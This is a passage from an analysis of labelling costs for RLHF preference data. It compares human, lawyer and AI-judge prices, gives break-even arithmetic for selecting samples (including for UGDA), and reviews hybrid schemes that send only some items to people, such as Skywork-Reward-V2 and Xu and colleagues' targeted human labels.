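| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | About $0.55 for three people's labels | $0.0025 self-hosted, $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro |
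| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | $0.001 with GPT-5.2 |

The lawyers' figure is an estimated $48,500 divided evenly over 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 scores, although the two tasks probably took different amounts of time. The estimate uses a rate of $125 an hour for some of the lawyers' time and $1,000 an hour for the rest.

AI labels are usually far cheaper, but a leading model that reasons at length can cost almost as much as a crowdworker. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $0.36 per example, assuming each takes about 10,000 tokens. The true cost of AI labels is also disputed. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* gives no dollar figure for its language models, saying any figure would be misleading, and notes that running them on a university cluster would have cost more than was spent.

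*HRLAIF* (2024) had already reported a gap between human and AI labelling prices. Paying three people to label one preference pair cost ¥6.3, while using GPT-3.5 to label nine responses to a prompt cost ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Those nine responses make 36 pairs, so the AI price was about ¥0.01 per pair.

### Fewer labels or cheaper labels

UGDA could save money by selecting samples so that fewer labels are needed, and its use of GPT-4 instead of people makes each label cheaper. Only the first saving would come from the ensemble and the influence filter, because anyone can switch to GPT-4 without them.

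Selection pays for itself when

(n_random − n_selected) · p > C,

where n_random and n_selected are the numbers of labels needed to reach the same quality with and without random choice, p is the price per label and C is the cost of selecting. As an illustration, suppose random choice needs 20,000 labels and selection needs 10,000. Suppose also that selection takes 100 GPU-hours at $2 each, so C is $200. The table gives the total for labels and selection, using Lambert's prices of $1 for people and $0.01 for AI.

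| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $20,000 | $200 |
| Selection | $10,200 | $300 |

Selection saves $9,800 with human labels. With AI labels it loses $100, because it costs $200 and saves only $100 on labels. Switching from human labels on randomly chosen samples to AI labels on selected ones cuts the bill from $20,000 to $300, but that saving comes from using AI labels, which would cost only $200 on randomly chosen samples.

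The break-even price in this example is $200/10,000, or $0.02 per label. A cheaper selection method would lower it, but selection could still save at most $200 with AI labels, because that is the whole label bill here. An engineer's time to build the gradient pipeline would cost more than that. With an expensive AI judge at $0.36 per label, selection saves $3,400 after its own cost, and at the lawyers' $16 it saves nearly $160,000.

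*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* gives real prices for the same four choices. Its selected training set had 530 comments, and its full set had 3,800.

| | People | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,800 comments | $316 | $4.10 |
| 530 selected comments | $44 | $0.57 |

Selecting comments cut the cost of human labels by $272 and of AI labels by $3.53. A single preliminary filtering step with a Llama model cost $6.14, more than selection could save on AI labels. Having GPT-5.2 label everything cost less than a tenth as much as having people label the selected comments. These are short comments with simple categories, so preference pairs would cost more to label, but the same comparison applies.

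UGDA's labelling cost depends on how many samples the policy produced. Anthropic's dataset has about 161,000 training examples. If the policy generated one response to each in both epochs, it produced 322,000 samples, and UGDA's two filters would leave 80,500. GPT-4 ratings at $0.01 each would cost $805, and human ratings at $1 each would cost $80,500. With the strictest thresholds, which gave better policies in the paper's tests, these costs would fall to about $290 and $29,000.

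Sun and colleagues did not measure how many labels selection saves, because they compared UGDA with random selection only at the same number of labels. To measure the saving, they would have to label more randomly selected samples until the two policies were equally good. The policies might never match, because UGDA's policies got worse as it relabelled more samples. Asghari and colleagues found a tenfold saving, but it came from selection and online learning together, so it doesn't show how much selection saves on its own either.

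### A measured cost of selection

Oh and colleagues timed one cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the policy on an H200 GPU. The cycle took 8.95 seconds with random choice and 180.93 seconds with their selection rule, or 20.2 times as long. The extra time went on generating a pool of candidate responses and calculating the policy's entropy and the reward margins.

The paper's settings imply about 156 cycles of 64 prompts, with four updates per cycle. A full run would take about 23 minutes with random choice and nearly 8 hours with selection. The extra time matters little to a team waiting weeks for human labels, but selection would take up most of the training time if the team used an AI judge that answers in seconds.

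The monetary overhead is modest. If each cycle labels 64 pairs, an H200 costs $4 an hour and selection halves the number of labels needed, then one selected cycle replaces two random ones. This adds 163 seconds, or about $0.18, and saves 64 labels, so selection would save money at any price above about $0.003 per label. In the experiments, however, selected pairs did no better than random ones, so selection added a small cost without saving labels.

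The 20.2-fold figure should not be applied to UGDA, because Oh and colleagues had to generate extra responses for their selection rule, whereas UGDA scores responses the policy has already generated. Their rule also uses no ensemble. Asghari and colleagues' method is closer to Oh and colleagues' rule, because it generates sixteen responses to choose each pair, eight times as many as a random pair needs.

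### What fresh human data adds

Paying people can be worthwhile even when GPT-4 is a hundred times cheaper, because the labels are not equivalent.

| Source of labels | New prompts | Human judgement | Current policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 relabelling | No | No | Yes |
| Human relabelling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh human data from the latest policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New prompts matter because relabelling can correct the reward models only on the kinds of request already in the policy's training prompts. If those prompts contain no questions about contracts, UGDA has no samples about contracts to select, however uncertain its reward models would be about them. A team buying fresh data can ask for prompts about contracts. Asghari and colleagues name prompt selection as future work, since their algorithm only chooses between responses.

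Human judgement matters because AI labellers make systematic mistakes. Lambert's textbook describes human preference data as having high noise and low bias, and AI preference data as having low noise and high bias. If n independent labels bear on the same question, the expected squared error of their average is

bias² + variance/n.

As an invented example of how the two kinds of error behave, suppose people have a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 1, while an AI judge has a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.2.

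| Labels | Error with people | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

In this example, a single AI label has a lower error than a single human label. But the AI judge is biased, so more AI labels can't bring the error below 0.25. Five human labels are therefore better than any number of AI labels, even though AI labels cost less.

Human labellers' errors are less likely than an AI labeller's to match those of the reward models, but this depends on how the labellers work. If a labeller copies a language model's answer, the buyer pays the human rate for an AI label. Buyers therefore need rules on the use of AI tools and a way to enforce them.

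### Sending only some items to people

Mixed schemes use AI for most labels and people for items where human judgement is likely to make a difference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the largest of these in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, starting from 40 million existing preference pairs. People first verified a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but they could not rely entirely on a language model and had to make the final judgement themselves.

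The first stage then ran for eight rounds:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models.
2. Test it on the pairs that people had verified.
3. For each verified pair, find similar unverified ones, taking more where the reward model did badly.
4. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs as examples in the prompt.

If the reward model gave the human choice a probability p of 50% or less, the method retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Above 50%, it retrieved 8 · (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 60% led to four new pairs and a probability of 90% led to a single pair. Each human judgement therefore also guided the choice and labelling of several other pairs.

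This selection rule can find errors that disagreement does not reveal. For example, if people have marked a response with a needless list as the worse one but the reward model scores it higher, the method searches for more pairs like that one. It needs human labels to start with and can only find errors that resemble those in the verified set.

The first stage produced about 1 million pairs, and a second stage covered tens of millions more without further human labels. Liu and colleagues kept a pair without paying for a new judgement when the best reward model was already confident in the pair's existing label. At this scale, selection saves money even with AI labels, because labelling all 40 million pairs at $0.01 each would cost $400,000.

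Reward models trained on the final 26 million pairs did better than earlier open ones. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. The pairs came from public datasets rather than from a policy in training, so the results show that careful labelling helps but don't test relabelling policy samples.

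In the scheme described earlier, Xu and colleagues used human labels for 6% of Anthropic's data. At Lambert's prices, those 9,700 or so labels would cost about $9,700, and GPT-4o labels for the random quarter of the data on which they ran the method would add about $400. Labelling every pair by hand would cost $161,000. Xu and colleagues then used DPO to train policies on the labels from their scheme, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the policies' responses to those of the supervised model.

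| Labels | Anthropic's data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels alone did almost as well as human labels on summaries but brought no improvement over the supervised model on Anthropic's data, so the value of paying people depends a good deal on the task. With about 4,000 test examples, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the lead that targeted human labels had over random ones on Anthropic's data is unlikely to be due to chance.

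However, some of the "human" labels in this experiment were the opposite of what the human chose. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed the ones it contradicted, which were 25% of the labels for Anthropic's data and 20% for the summaries. They did this because the public datasets contain many mistakes, and policies trained on the reversed labels did win more often. But labels that already agree with one reward model are easier for another to learn, so with real labellers, matching full human labelling would probably take more than 6%.

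Sending every difficult item to people is not always right. The Allen Institute for AI's *Hybrid Preferences* points out that people also make mistakes, especially on complex examples or subjects outside their expertise. Its method learns which items should go to people and which to a language model. For a difficult legal question, the useful choice may be between a language model and a lawyer who costs $16, because a cheaper human labeller may be less accurate than either.

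Even a small budget would cover some human labels for UGDA. The random check of 59 samples on which the reward models agree would cost $59 at Lambert's lower price, or about $930 if lawyers did the labelling.
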